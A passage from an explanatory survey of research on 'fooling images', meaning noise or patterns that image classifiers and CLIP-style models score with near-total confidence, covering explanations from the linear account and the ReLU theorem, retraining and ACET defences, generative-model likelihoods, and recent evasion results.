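- A square lies just across the boundary from a correctly classified photograph. It stands for a photograph with an adversarial perturbation.
- A pentagon lies deep in the region and far from the photographs. It stands for images from a random or blank start, made by pixel ascent or by the directly encoded search.
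- Triangles, also far from the photographs, stand for CPPN images, which have distinguishing features in a more regular arrangement.

According to the caption, images from a random or blank start have blurry features of the class but don't look like training images. Gradient ascent adds those features because they raise the classifier's confidence, but nothing in the procedure rewards the rest of a realistic picture, such as one body with its parts in the right places, a background and consistent lighting.

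The diagram illustrates a hypothesis, and its distances aren't measurements. "Far from the photographs" can be misleading for pixel ascent, because the runs began almost exactly at the average photograph. In ordinary distance between pixel values, the squared distance from that average to a photograph is, on average, half the squared distance between two photographs chosen at random. Unless ascent moves the image a long way from the average, the final image may be closer to a typical photograph than another photograph would be. It differs from photographs because it lacks their structure, which plain distance captures poorly.

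Some of the experimental results fit the idea of a large region of high-confidence images. Three different methods all found images that the classifier labeled with very high confidence. Separate evolutionary runs produced different patterns for the same class, and pixel ascent produced different pictures when it started from different noise. This variety would be surprising if only a few odd images other than photographs could get high confidence.

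Kumano and colleagues tested whether networks classify fooling images confidently only because the images contain real features of the class, such as stitching or something like an armadillo's shell. They searched for images in which a person could see no such feature, using networks for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. A network called VGG16 gave an all-black image 0% confidence for "plane". After a search changed five pixels, the average confidence was 99%. Changing five pixels of the black image gave the same result for each of the other nine classes.

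Visible class features are therefore not necessary for high confidence, at least for that network. But the result depended a good deal on the background. On a blue background, changing five pixels left the confidence at 0% for cars, dogs, frogs, horses and trucks. On ImageNet, Kumano and colleagues found one gray image with ten changed pixels that ResNet-50 classified as a centipede with 91% confidence, but only after a much longer search.

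They then compared the dotted images with photographs inside VGG16. In the second-to-last layer, just before the class scores, the black images classified as planes produced values close to those for real planes. The comparison used a two-dimensional summary of that layer, which could hide differences in other directions. Still, it suggests that an image whose pixels look nothing like a plane isn't necessarily far from real planes in the network's later layers. A "feature of the class" can therefore mean either a pattern that people associate with planes or a pattern that produces the network's internal response to planes. Photographs of planes contain both kinds, while the dotted images contain only the second.

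Besides retraining networks on fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that generative models, which represent p(x,y), may be harder to fool because such images could be detected by their low p(x). This depends on the model giving low probability to strange images, including images optimized against it.

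## 2014 to 2019: why confidence is high far from the training data

For their second assumption, Nguyen and colleagues cited *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). Most of that paper concerns altered photographs, but an appendix covers "rubbish class examples", inputs that a person would assign to none of a classifier's categories. The paper gives the same explanation for both, that the networks are too linear.

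In the ten-input example from the first section, moving every input in the direction of its weight's sign added up to a large change in the score. With n inputs, weights of average size m and moves of size ε, the change is ε × m × n. Doubling ε doubles the change, and the score never levels off. A deep network joins such weighted sums with simple rules, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Maxout units, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in many of their tests, output the largest of several weighted sums. Designers choose such parts because they make networks easier to train, but according to Goodfellow and colleagues, they also produce extreme scores at inputs far from the training data.

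If the n changes have random signs, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by only about ε × m × √n, assuming weights of similar size. For AlexNet's 154,587 inputs, n is 393 times as large as √n. Pixel ascent can therefore move a nearly linear score hundreds of times as far as random noise of the same strength.

### Noise with no search, or with one step

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether rubbish examples are hard to find. They generated 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and gave them to classifiers trained on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Since noise is not a digit, they counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5.

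| Classifier trained on digits | Errors on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with ten independent outputs | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | none |

A classifier doesn't need to be deep to make this mistake, since softmax regression makes it with a single layer of weighted sums followed by softmax. Replacing softmax with independent yes-or-no outputs removed some of the errors, but most remained. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 did about as badly as the one for digits. It made errors on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%.

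The essay *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* describes the same weakness in a single-layer image classifier. The classifier's 12.3 million weights connect 64 by 64 pixel images directly to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its top prediction is correct only about 3% of the time. Adding a scaled-down copy of the goldfish weights to random noise is enough to make the classifier label the noise "goldfish".

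The noise in the MNIST test, however, had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, whereas pixel values elsewhere in the paper lie between 0 and 1. If that scale applies here too, about two thirds of the noise values were impossible for a pixel, and half were negative. A typical noise image was also about as long (measured by the square root of its summed squares) as an all-white picture, the longest valid image, and much longer than a digit on a black background. Much of the high confidence may therefore come from the size of the inputs. That would fit the linear account, but it would make the test a poor guide to noise that a camera or an image file could contain.

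Plain noise also doesn't produce a class on demand. Of the maxout network's errors on MNIST, 45.3% were 5s and none were 8s. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were frogs, while airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships and trucks never came up. To get a chosen class i, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to a noise image x:

```
x + ε × (gradient of p_i at x)
```

If the classifier's confidence in class i was below 50% for the resulting image, they drew new noise and tried again. A single try succeeded 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes. Every try succeeded for frogs and trucks, although the classifier had never labeled plain noise as a truck. Airplanes had the lowest success rate, 24.7%, so producing one took only about four tries on average.

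Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues were "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. But 50% confidence among ten classes is a much easier target than 99.99% among 1,000, and Goodfellow and colleagues themselves warn that one step may work less often with more classes, because it can raise confidence in the wrong class. They also attributed the geometric patterns in the evolved images to the search method, and denied that such patterns have any unique power to cause false positives. Later evidence fits that denial, since static and scattered dots have also fooled ImageNet classifiers. The patterns can still contribute to confidence, though, as removing copies of a motif lowered AlexNet's confidence somewhat.

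### A proof for ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) formalized and proved the idea in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. For almost any input, multiplying all its values by a larger and larger number makes the network's confidence in some class approach 100%. The theorem covers networks that combine ReLU units with fully connected, convolutional, residual and pooling layers, which included most image classifiers at the time.

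The proof begins with the fact that each unit in a ReLU network is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. As long as no unit switches, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which collapses into a single weighted sum. Each class score then has the form v·x + a, with its own weights v and constant a. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a region with flat sides, and the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. The number of regions may be enormous, but it is finite because the network has finitely many units. A function with this structure is called piecewise affine.

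Now follow the ray αx outward from the all-zero input. Once the ray leaves a region it can't come back, since the straight line between the two visits would have to lie inside the region too. With finitely many regions to pass through, the ray must reach one that it never leaves. There, the gap between the scores of classes k and l is

```
gap = α × (v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)
```

The first term grows in proportion to α while the constants stay fixed, so the class with the largest v·x eventually leads all others by an arbitrarily large margin. Two classes could stay tied only if they had identical weights in that region, or if x pointed in one of a few exceptional directions.

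Suppose there are two classes, the constants are zero and the gap at x is 0.5. The leading class then gets 62% confidence. Multiplying x by 20 without leaving the region adds no new evidence for the class, but it raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%. With ten classes and the other nine tied, the same scaling raises the confidence from 15% to 99.96%.

A common correction for overconfident classifiers, dividing all class scores by a constant before applying softmax, doesn't solve the problem. If the constant is 10, the input has to move about ten times as far along the ray to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change to the architecture could remove the effect.

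Radial basis function (RBF) networks show that a classifier can behave differently. They compute scores from distances to stored points instead of from weighted sums of the inputs. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyze, the score of class k is

```
S_k(x) = Σ_l A_kl × exp(−γ × ||x − x_l||²)
```

where the x_l are the training images, the A_kl are learned numbers and γ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades. Far from all of them, every term is nearly zero. All K classes then have nearly the same score, and softmax gives each a probability close to 1/K. The RBF network in the noise test could therefore avoid errors without ever having trained on noise.

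The RBF network also lost confidence on altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues report that it misclassified 55.4% of them, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. However, an RBF unit responds only near one point, so it generalizes poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with similar units, but those that resisted altered images had high error even on their training data. A classifier can therefore avoid overconfidence far from its training data, but it is hard to do this without giving up the parts that make deep networks trainable.

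### Pixels have a maximum

An image can't be scaled to infinity, because its pixel values stop at black and white. Hein and colleagues say the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. They tested how much of the effect remains by scaling uniform noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipping every value back into the valid range. The table gives the results for four normally trained networks, along with those from a second experiment on noise whose values were in the valid range from the start. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

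| Trained on | Median scaling for 99.9% confidence | Clipped noise above 95% confidence | Average confidence, test images | Average confidence, valid noise | Same noise after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

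Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images kept a confidence above 95%, so images with valid pixel values can also get high confidence. For the three color datasets, though, the clipped images were mostly white with a few colored specks. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes 88% of its values past the maximum, and multiplying it by 28.1 pushes 96% past it. The 10,000 trials for each network therefore used almost the same image, and they tested near-white images more than noise in general. MNIST is the better test, since a factor of 1.5 clips only a third of the pixels.

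The second experiment is closer to pixel ascent. Hein and colleagues made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half from uniform noise, then blurred them all and stretched their pixel values to the full range. Average confidence on this noise was well below that on test images in all four cases. On MNIST, confidence alone separated digits from noise almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. After 200 steps of gradient ascent, which could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence on the noise was 100.0% for every network. The MNIST AUROC fell to 0.031, so the network was now nearly always more confident on optimized noise than on a real digit. In the paper's examples, the optimized noise does not visibly resemble digits or photographs.

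Being unlike the training images is therefore not enough to explain 99.99% confidence. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that diagrams with two input dimensions are misleading here. In such a diagram, the obvious way to make an outlier is to multiply a training example by a large number. For a picture, this raises the intensity, and it isn't clear that a brighter digit should count as unfamiliar. An image can be unfamiliar because of what it contains, even if none of its pixel values are extreme.

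For inputs that are unfamiliar in this sense, confidence often falls. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) measured this on eight datasets, with convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift toward the single prediction that would work best if it were given for every input. For a classifier, that is the share of each class in the training set, so ten equally common classes would get 10% each. The researchers traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced smaller numbers than familiar ones, so the output depended mostly on the network's built-in constants.

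Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. In one, they altered digits with a step along the input gradient, and the network's internal values grew in every layer while its predictions moved away from the cautious answer. They suggest that the optimization makes the internal values line up better with the weights. Pixel ascent from a blank start would have to do the same, although this test used only altered digits.

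A formula from Pearce and colleagues makes the point precisely. Let z be the list of numbers in the last layer before the class scores, and w_c the weights for class c. Ignoring the constant term,

```
S_c = ||w_c|| × ||z|| × cos(angle between w_c and z)
```

A score can grow because z gets longer or because it points closer to the direction of the class weights. Unfamiliar pictures tend to produce a short z pointing in an unusual direction, which keeps confidence down. Gradient ascent counteracts both tendencies by changing the pixels in ways that lengthen z in the direction of the class weights. An image can therefore be far from every photograph in its pixels but close to real examples of the class in the last layer, as the dotted black images were in VGG16.

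Pearce and colleagues estimated how often networks make this error on ordinary unfamiliar pictures. They trained networks on five small image datasets and tried to use each network's confidence to tell its training dataset from the other four. They attributed an average loss of 7.4 points of AUROC to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar pictures produce the same values in the last layer. They attributed another 4.2 points to how softmax treats values that didn't overlap, including those far out in high-confidence regions. The figures exclude images made by optimization, so the balance could be different for fooling images.

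They also searched by random sampling, without gradients or mutation. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels of pure black or white, trained a network on them, and gave it about 100 million random patterns out of the 2⁸¹ possible ones. For each digit, they kept the five patterns that the network classified with the most confidence. These were noisy, but according to the researchers all of them had features reminiscent of the digit. At least for this tiny problem, high confidence in a random image was a sign of digit-like features. However, the search covered a minute fraction of the possible patterns, and pixel ascent can reach images that random sampling would almost never find.

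### Objections to the linear account

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) dispute that linearity explains why small changes fool a classifier. They argue that as the number of pixels grows, the effect of a small change and the score of the original image grow in the same proportion. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size to tell 3s from 7s. The changes needed to fool the two classifiers looked equally strong, though the larger images had more than fifty times as many pixels.

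This objection is weaker for a blank start, because the image has no correct class for gradient ascent to overcome and its pixels can change as much as their range allows.

Their other argument uses two invented classes of pictures. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on them learned to ignore the left half and add up the pixels on the right. To change its answer for a picture with a black right half, one has to turn that half white, which makes the picture a true member of the other class.

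To extend the example to unfamiliar images, we can scale the classifier so that it gives −10 to the black class and +10 to the white class. Uniform noise over the whole picture averages to gray on the right, so its score is typically within about 0.1 of zero and the classifier's confidence is near 52%. Doubling all the pixel values without clipping raises the score to about +10. Linearity therefore guarantees high confidence far enough from the training data, but it doesn't determine the confidence for unfamiliar images inside the pixel range, which depends on the weights the classifier has learned.

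Real images differ a lot in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others. Tanay and Griffin's explanation is that a classifier can put large weights on the directions that hardly vary with almost no effect on its accuracy. They call this tilting the boundary. In one calculation, the images' variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle toward the nearly constant direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the images, but the classifier's weights then lie almost entirely along that direction. Their paper doesn't discuss blank starts, but gradient ascent on the pixels would follow those weights and make such a classifier very confident by changing the image in a direction in which real images barely differ.

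Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear account more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their algorithm finds every point on a straight line through image space where the network switches from one linear piece to another. Lines from test images to slightly altered copies that fooled the network crossed many pieces. On MNIST, the median line in the fooling direction crossed them 1.36 times as densely as a line in a random direction. The gradient also varied between pieces, differing along the line from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the basic assumption of the linear account is false.

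Sotoudeh and Thakur's result doesn't contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which allows the ray to cross any number of pieces before it reaches the last one. It matters for pixel ascent on valid images, which happens well before that point. If the gradient changes this much over a short distance near a photograph, one can't safely predict the outcome of a long climb from the gradient at the start. But they measured no lines that begin at noise, and a score can rise fairly steadily even if its slope keeps changing. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten class scores of a maxout network as they moved one digit farther along a fooling direction. The scores changed along long, visibly straight stretches and became extreme once the picture had turned into rubbish. The plot covers only one digit and one network, but it spans the kind of distance that matters for pixel ascent.

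### Networks that aren't built from ReLUs alone

Later theory qualifies the ReLU result by showing that two changes to the classifier can reduce its confidence far from the training data. The first is to use a Bayesian network, which averages its predictions over many settings of the weights that fit the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence mainly to using a single setting. With two classes, the average score still grows with distance from the data, but so does the disagreement between the settings, and the confidence can level off below 100%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that such networks can still be overconfident, though less so than ordinary ones. The second change is to add another network that detects whether an input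 is familiar. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) does this and proves that the joint confidence falls as inputs move away from the data.

The other qualification comes from layer normalization, a standard part of transformers. It takes the numbers in a layer, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. If all the numbers become 20 times as large, so does the standard deviation, and the result is unchanged. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded for every input. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. The paper extends the result to almost all popular activation functions and, under certain conditions, to many other architectures. The theorem is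 about networks trained to predict a number, so it doesn't establish how confident a classifier will be.

Confidence can be close to 100% even when the class scores are bounded. Vision transformers usually apply layer normalization just before they compute these scores. In ViT-B/16, this produces a vector of 768 numbers whose length is at most about 27.7 for any image, ignoring a learned rescaling. If the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their scores can differ by at most 27.7. But a lead of 16.1 over each of the other 999 classes is enough for 99.99% confidence. Unlimited growth in the scores therefore can't explain high confidence in this network, yet ViT-B/16 was easier to fool than ResNet-50 in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues.

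## 2014 to 2026: training classifiers to be unsure about such images

An ordinary classifier has no "none of the above" class, so one remedy is to add one, fill it with images that fooled the classifier, and retrain. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in 2014 with abstract patterns they had evolved using CPPNs. After each round of retraining, they evolved new patterns against the network to see whether it had become harder to fool.

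Adding a class for evolved patterns did not lastingly lower the confidence of networks trained on handwritten digits when they were shown new patterns. The extra class began with 6,000 patterns, about as many as there are images of each digit, and grew by 1,000 per round until it made up about a quarter of the training set. Median confidence in newly evolved patterns was 99.99% for the original network and 99.15% for the 15th network in the series. It fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but each time it was back above 97% for the next network.

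On ImageNet, by contrast, one round of retraining cut the network's median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%, and its error rate on ordinary photographs did not increase. The retraining set included 9,000 patterns, about seven times the number of images in an ordinary class. Retraining with a smaller share of patterns didn't prevent fooling.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a network can distinguish CPPN patterns from photographs more easily than from digits. That seems plausible, since a digit is also a few smooth strokes on a plain background. They also gave the retrained ImageNet network 70 recognizable CPPN images from Picbreeder. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had not been trained on any like these. The network had apparently learned what CPPN images look like in general, which makes the drop to 11.7% less reassuring. The paper doesn't test the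 retrained network on images made by pixel ascent, which look different.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 on three ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 training images for the extra class. The table gives the median confidence before and after retraining for the two evolutionary searches and for SPOOF, Gupta and colleagues' method of changing single pixels on a black image.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
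|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN encoding | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct encoding, larger budget | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
| SPOOF | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Only one of the nine combinations improved much. The SPOOF figures after retraining come from three times as many tries per class, so they show that the search still succeeds, but not that it became easier. Gupta and colleagues also retrained only each network's last layer, which can reweight the features that earlier layers compute but can't add new ones. This may be why AlexNet's median for CPPN patterns fell by only 7 points. It fell by 76 points in 2014, when Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network for about ten days.

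Plain noise is a simpler source of negative examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, without losing accuracy on real images. A single gradient step from such noise still produced images that fooled it. Noise samples rarely point in the direction of the input gradient, so a network can learn to make no errors on the noise used in training and still be confident about images a short distance away.

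### Low confidence on noise and on everything near it

Hein and colleagues turned this observation into a training method. They proposed two additions to the usual loss, neither of which needs an extra class. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), penalizes confidence on noise images. The second, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), penalizes the highest confidence that a search can find near each noise image. With z for a noise image and u for an image near it, the losses are

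```
CEDA:  loss on real images + λ × average over z of [ max_c log p_c(z) ]
ACET:  loss on real images + λ × average over z of [ max_u max_c log p_c(u) ]
```

The bracketed term is smallest when all classes get the same probability, which is 10% for ten classes. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and made half of each training batch noise. In ACET, each pixel of u may differ from z by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. ACET searches for the worst u with 40 steps of gradient ascent, each moving a pixel by up to 0.0075, so the steps can just cover the allowed distance. It repeats this short ascent from noise throughout training and adjusts the weights to lower the classifier's confidence on the resulting images.

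For the test, Hein and colleagues ran the 200-step ascent from the previous section on new noise. The table lists the average confidence afterward.

| Trained on | Lowest possible | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 10% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

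Classifiers trained with CEDA had the lowest possible confidence on noise images from all four datasets when no gradient ascent was applied. On three of the datasets, gradient ascent on the noise removed almost all of that protection. ACET's protection remained, with almost no loss of accuracy. The error rate on CIFAR-10 test photographs was 8.87% with normal training and 8.44% with ACET.

This is the clearest success against optimized noise, but the test closely resembles the training, since both use the same noise recipe and the same limit of 0.3 per pixel. A long ascent from a blank image could end well outside the neighborhoods that ACET covers.

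The scaling test gives some idea of what happens there. ACET doesn't change the architecture, so the theorem about ReLU networks still applies, and multiplying noise by a large enough number must eventually produce high confidence. With ACET, that number was often much larger. The median factor for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, although it stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues then clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values. Confidence stayed above 95% for none of the images on MNIST or CIFAR-100, 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 50.2% on SVHN. The median factor on SVHN was 49.8, so the clipped images are again nearly white. They look nothing like the blurred noise used in training, so it isn't surprising that the training had less influence on them.

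Low confidence on noise also doesn't guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar photographs. The network trained on CIFAR-10 with ACET averaged 26.3% confidence on images of house numbers, down from 80.0% with normal training. On photographs from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the average was 76.4% with either method. Hein and colleagues mention concurrent work by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich on outlier exposure, which is similar to CEDA but uses large collections of existing images instead of noise. Real pictures are closer to what a camera might supply, but training only on them, without searching around them, could leave the same kind of gap that CEDA left around noise.

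### Does a model of p(x) notice?

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that a generative model could identify fooling images by the low probability density, p(x), it assigned to them. By 2018, such models worked well enough on small photographs for researchers to test part of this idea.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several kinds of generative model on one set of images and measured the probability density each gave to images from another. They reported it in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so a lower figure means a higher density. A Glow model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 needed 3.464 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.389 for house numbers from SVHN. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference over a whole image is about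 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high for the house numbers.

The same thing happened with models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of generative model. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers did not prefer CIFAR-10 photographs, so the effect is not symmetric.

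The CIFAR-10 model needed only 0.589 bits per dimension for images of a single uniform color, which made them the most probable images of all. Pixel ascent often begins with such an image, so a threshold on p(x) would not flag it at the start of the ascent.

This can happen in a simple distribution where each sample consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nearly every sample lies about 55 units from the center, roughly the square root of 3,072. Yet the density at the center is about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical sample. The point with the highest density therefore looks nothing like a typical sample, and practically no samples land near it.

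Nalisnick and colleagues explain the house numbers in a similar way. Their approximate calculation for a simplified version of Glow shows that when two datasets have the same average image, the one whose pixels vary less gets the higher density. House numbers have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 photographs and a lower variance in all three color channels. As the explanation predicts, moving every pixel toward medium gray raised the density the model assigned to both sets of images.

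The study doesn't include fooling images. Dense static might well get a low density, since a model can't predict one pixel from the next. A black image with a few colored dots, like those from SPOOF, is nearly uniform and could easily get a high one. Nalisnick and colleagues note that generative models can detect unfamiliar images with other measures or with changes to their training, including exposure to outliers. Their results count against the simplest form of the proposal, rejecting an image when p(x) is low. Better models might not solve the problem, because the normal distribution in the example has the same property even though it describes its samples perfectly.

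### Classifiers that look for a whole digit

Generative models can also classify images. One trains a separate model of p(x|y) for each class and picks the class under which the image is most probable. Being generative does not by itself protect a model against adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues had tested one that classified 99.12% of ordinary digits correctly but misclassified 97.5% of adversarially perturbed digits.

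Schott, Rauber and colleagues designed a more elaborate version, called analysis by synthesis (ABS), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). ABS has ten generative networks, one for each digit. Each network draws versions of its digit from a short list of numbers that controls features such as slant or thickness. To classify an image, ABS searches for each network's closest match. It tries 8,000 random settings of these numbers per digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. The score ℓ_y for digit y is higher when the match is closer, with a deduction for unusual settings.

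ABS then turns the scores into probabilities with a modified softmax:

```
p(y|x) = ( exp(α ℓ_y) + η ) / Σ_c ( exp(α ℓ_c) + η )
```

The small constant η handles cases like the static in the first section, which Bayes' rule classified as a goldfish with near-certainty. The static's probability was minuscule in both classes, so adding even 0.001 to each number makes them practically equal, and each class gets 50%. Schott and colleagues also tried the modified softmax in ordinary networks and found no improvement on unrecognizable images. The constant only helps if the scores for such images are low, and gradient ascent can make them high in an ordinary network.

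Schott and colleagues tested ABS with fooling images, which they call distal adversarials. They started from random noise and used gradient ascent until a network gave a chosen digit a probability of at least 90%. An ordinary convolutional network and a robust classifier, then the best defense against small adversarial perturbations, both reached that level on images that don't look like digits. ABS did not. Its scores depend on the distance to the nearest digit it can generate, so noise far from every digit gets low scores from all ten networks, as it does in an RBF network.

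The evidence for this is thin, though. The paper illustrates it with images for the digit 1 and gives no success rates. Because ABS runs a search for every image, one can't compute its input gradient in the ordinary way, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give it an unfair advantage. They point out that most earlier defenses against adversarial perturbations had only kept attacks from finding adversarial images that still existed. Noise is also a fairly easy case for a method based on distance. A blank start would be a harder test, because a black image is much closer to a thin 1 than noise is.

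Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, had reached a similar result without a generative model. Their network stores 2,000 patterns, called memories, each the size of an image. It measures how strongly the image overlaps with each memory, raises that number to a power n (or sets it to zero if it is negative), and combines the results into ten class outputs. With n = 2, the network is much like an ordinary ReLU network. Larger powers give more weight to the best match. If one memory has an overlap of 10 and another has 8, the first counts about 1.6 times as much as the second when n is 2, and about 800 times as much when n is 30.

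The memories a network learns depend on the power n. At n = 2 or 3, most hold fragments that help to recognize several digits, while at n = 20 or 30, most hold something close to a complete digit. All four networks had similar accuracy, misclassifying between 1.4% and 1.8% of test digits.

Pixel ascent clearly distinguishes the four networks. For each network, Krotov and Hopfield made 1,000 images from Gaussian noise, 100 per digit, by following the gradient until the image stopped changing. They then tested all four networks on each set.

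The images made with n = 2 look like speckled noise. The n = 2 network gave them an average confidence of 98.5%. This was its maximum, because Krotov and Hopfield had scaled the softmax so that perfect outputs would give that value, in line with an error rate of about 1.5%. The n = 3 network was also very confident. The networks with n = 20 and n = 30 gave the same images about 10% confidence, the lowest possible value for ten classes.

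Low confidence in images made for another network is a weak test, since the images might only suit the network they came from. Krotov and Hopfield also ran the ascent directly on the high-power networks, which turned the noise into readable digits. All four networks classified the digits made with n = 30 with high confidence. Every step of the ascent had the same length, however small the gradient, so a nearly flat region shouldn't have stopped the search. The digits were probably readable because a single memory dominates the gradient when n is large, and that memory is already a picture of a digit.

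Krotov and Hopfield tried raising the power of the activation function in an ordinary deep network, and found that this worked better than ReLUs but worse than their own design.

It is unclear whether either approach works beyond digits. Krotov and Hopfield tested their networks only on MNIST digits, and ABS classified only 54% of photographs correctly in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10. Handwritten digits are centered strokes on a black background, and a few thousand stored or drawn examples cover them well, but photographs of dogs vary far more in pose, lighting and background.

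### Larger models

Models that match images to text have a weakness similar to that of ImageNet classifiers. The best known is CLIP, which has one network for images and one for captions. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and the match score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The maximum score is 1, but a photograph and a fitting caption typically score about 0.3.

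Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that match many captions. They started from a random image and took 1,000 gradient steps, each raising the score of whichever caption currently matched worst. In one experiment the captions were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. The *Mona Lisa* scored 0.32 for its own title, and none of the ten paintings scored above 0.33. The optimized image, which a person can't recognize as anything, scored 0.54 or 0.55 for each of the ten captions.

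CLIP responded differently to ordinary random noise, which scored below 0.2 for every painting and 0.28 for the caption "Random noise image". The optimized image scored 0.24 for that caption, less than half its score as a Leonardo.

In a second experiment, one image optimized for 25 ImageNet classes outscored 99.92% of the real validation photographs of those classes. It also outscored an average of 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes.

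These scores are cosine similarities, not confidences. If an image matches 25 captions about equally well, softmax would split the probability among them, so a classifier built on CLIP might be quite unsure about the image. The danger is greater in image search, which ranks pictures against one caption, because the same strange image could come first for many different queries. The result also shows that scores can be exaggerated without softmax or unlimited growth, since a cosine can't exceed 1.

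Freiberger and colleagues blame the modality gap, a known defect in such models. The lists of numbers for images and those for captions lie in separate regions, which keeps real photographs from scoring much above 0.3. An image that doesn't resemble any photograph can end up closer to the captions. The optimized image outscored 99.92% of photographs before the researchers moved the two regions closer together, and 3.2% afterward. However, a new image optimized against the corrected model outscored 63.2%. Two later models, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable, but in those tests the search started from a real photograph.

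In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) examined whether standard detectors catch images that have lost their recognizable content. Borji started from correctly classified photographs and used the gradient to move each image at least a set distance from the original while keeping its label. On CIFAR-10, the pictures became colored noise, yet the classifier's confidence stayed at about 100%. A second network still recognized 48.5% of them, so they kept more content than images made from a blank start, but a person could not identify many of them.

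Two detectors, one based on confidence and the other on the overall level of the class scores, caught none of these images. A third detector compared the network's internal values with those for ordinary photographs and caught every one. It uses many more dimensions than the comparison in which the dotted images of Kumano and colleagues had seemed close to real planes. But when Borji included this detector in the optimization, the new images evaded it and kept their labels just as reliably. Adversarial training, the method behind robust classifiers, didn't make the images harder to produce either.

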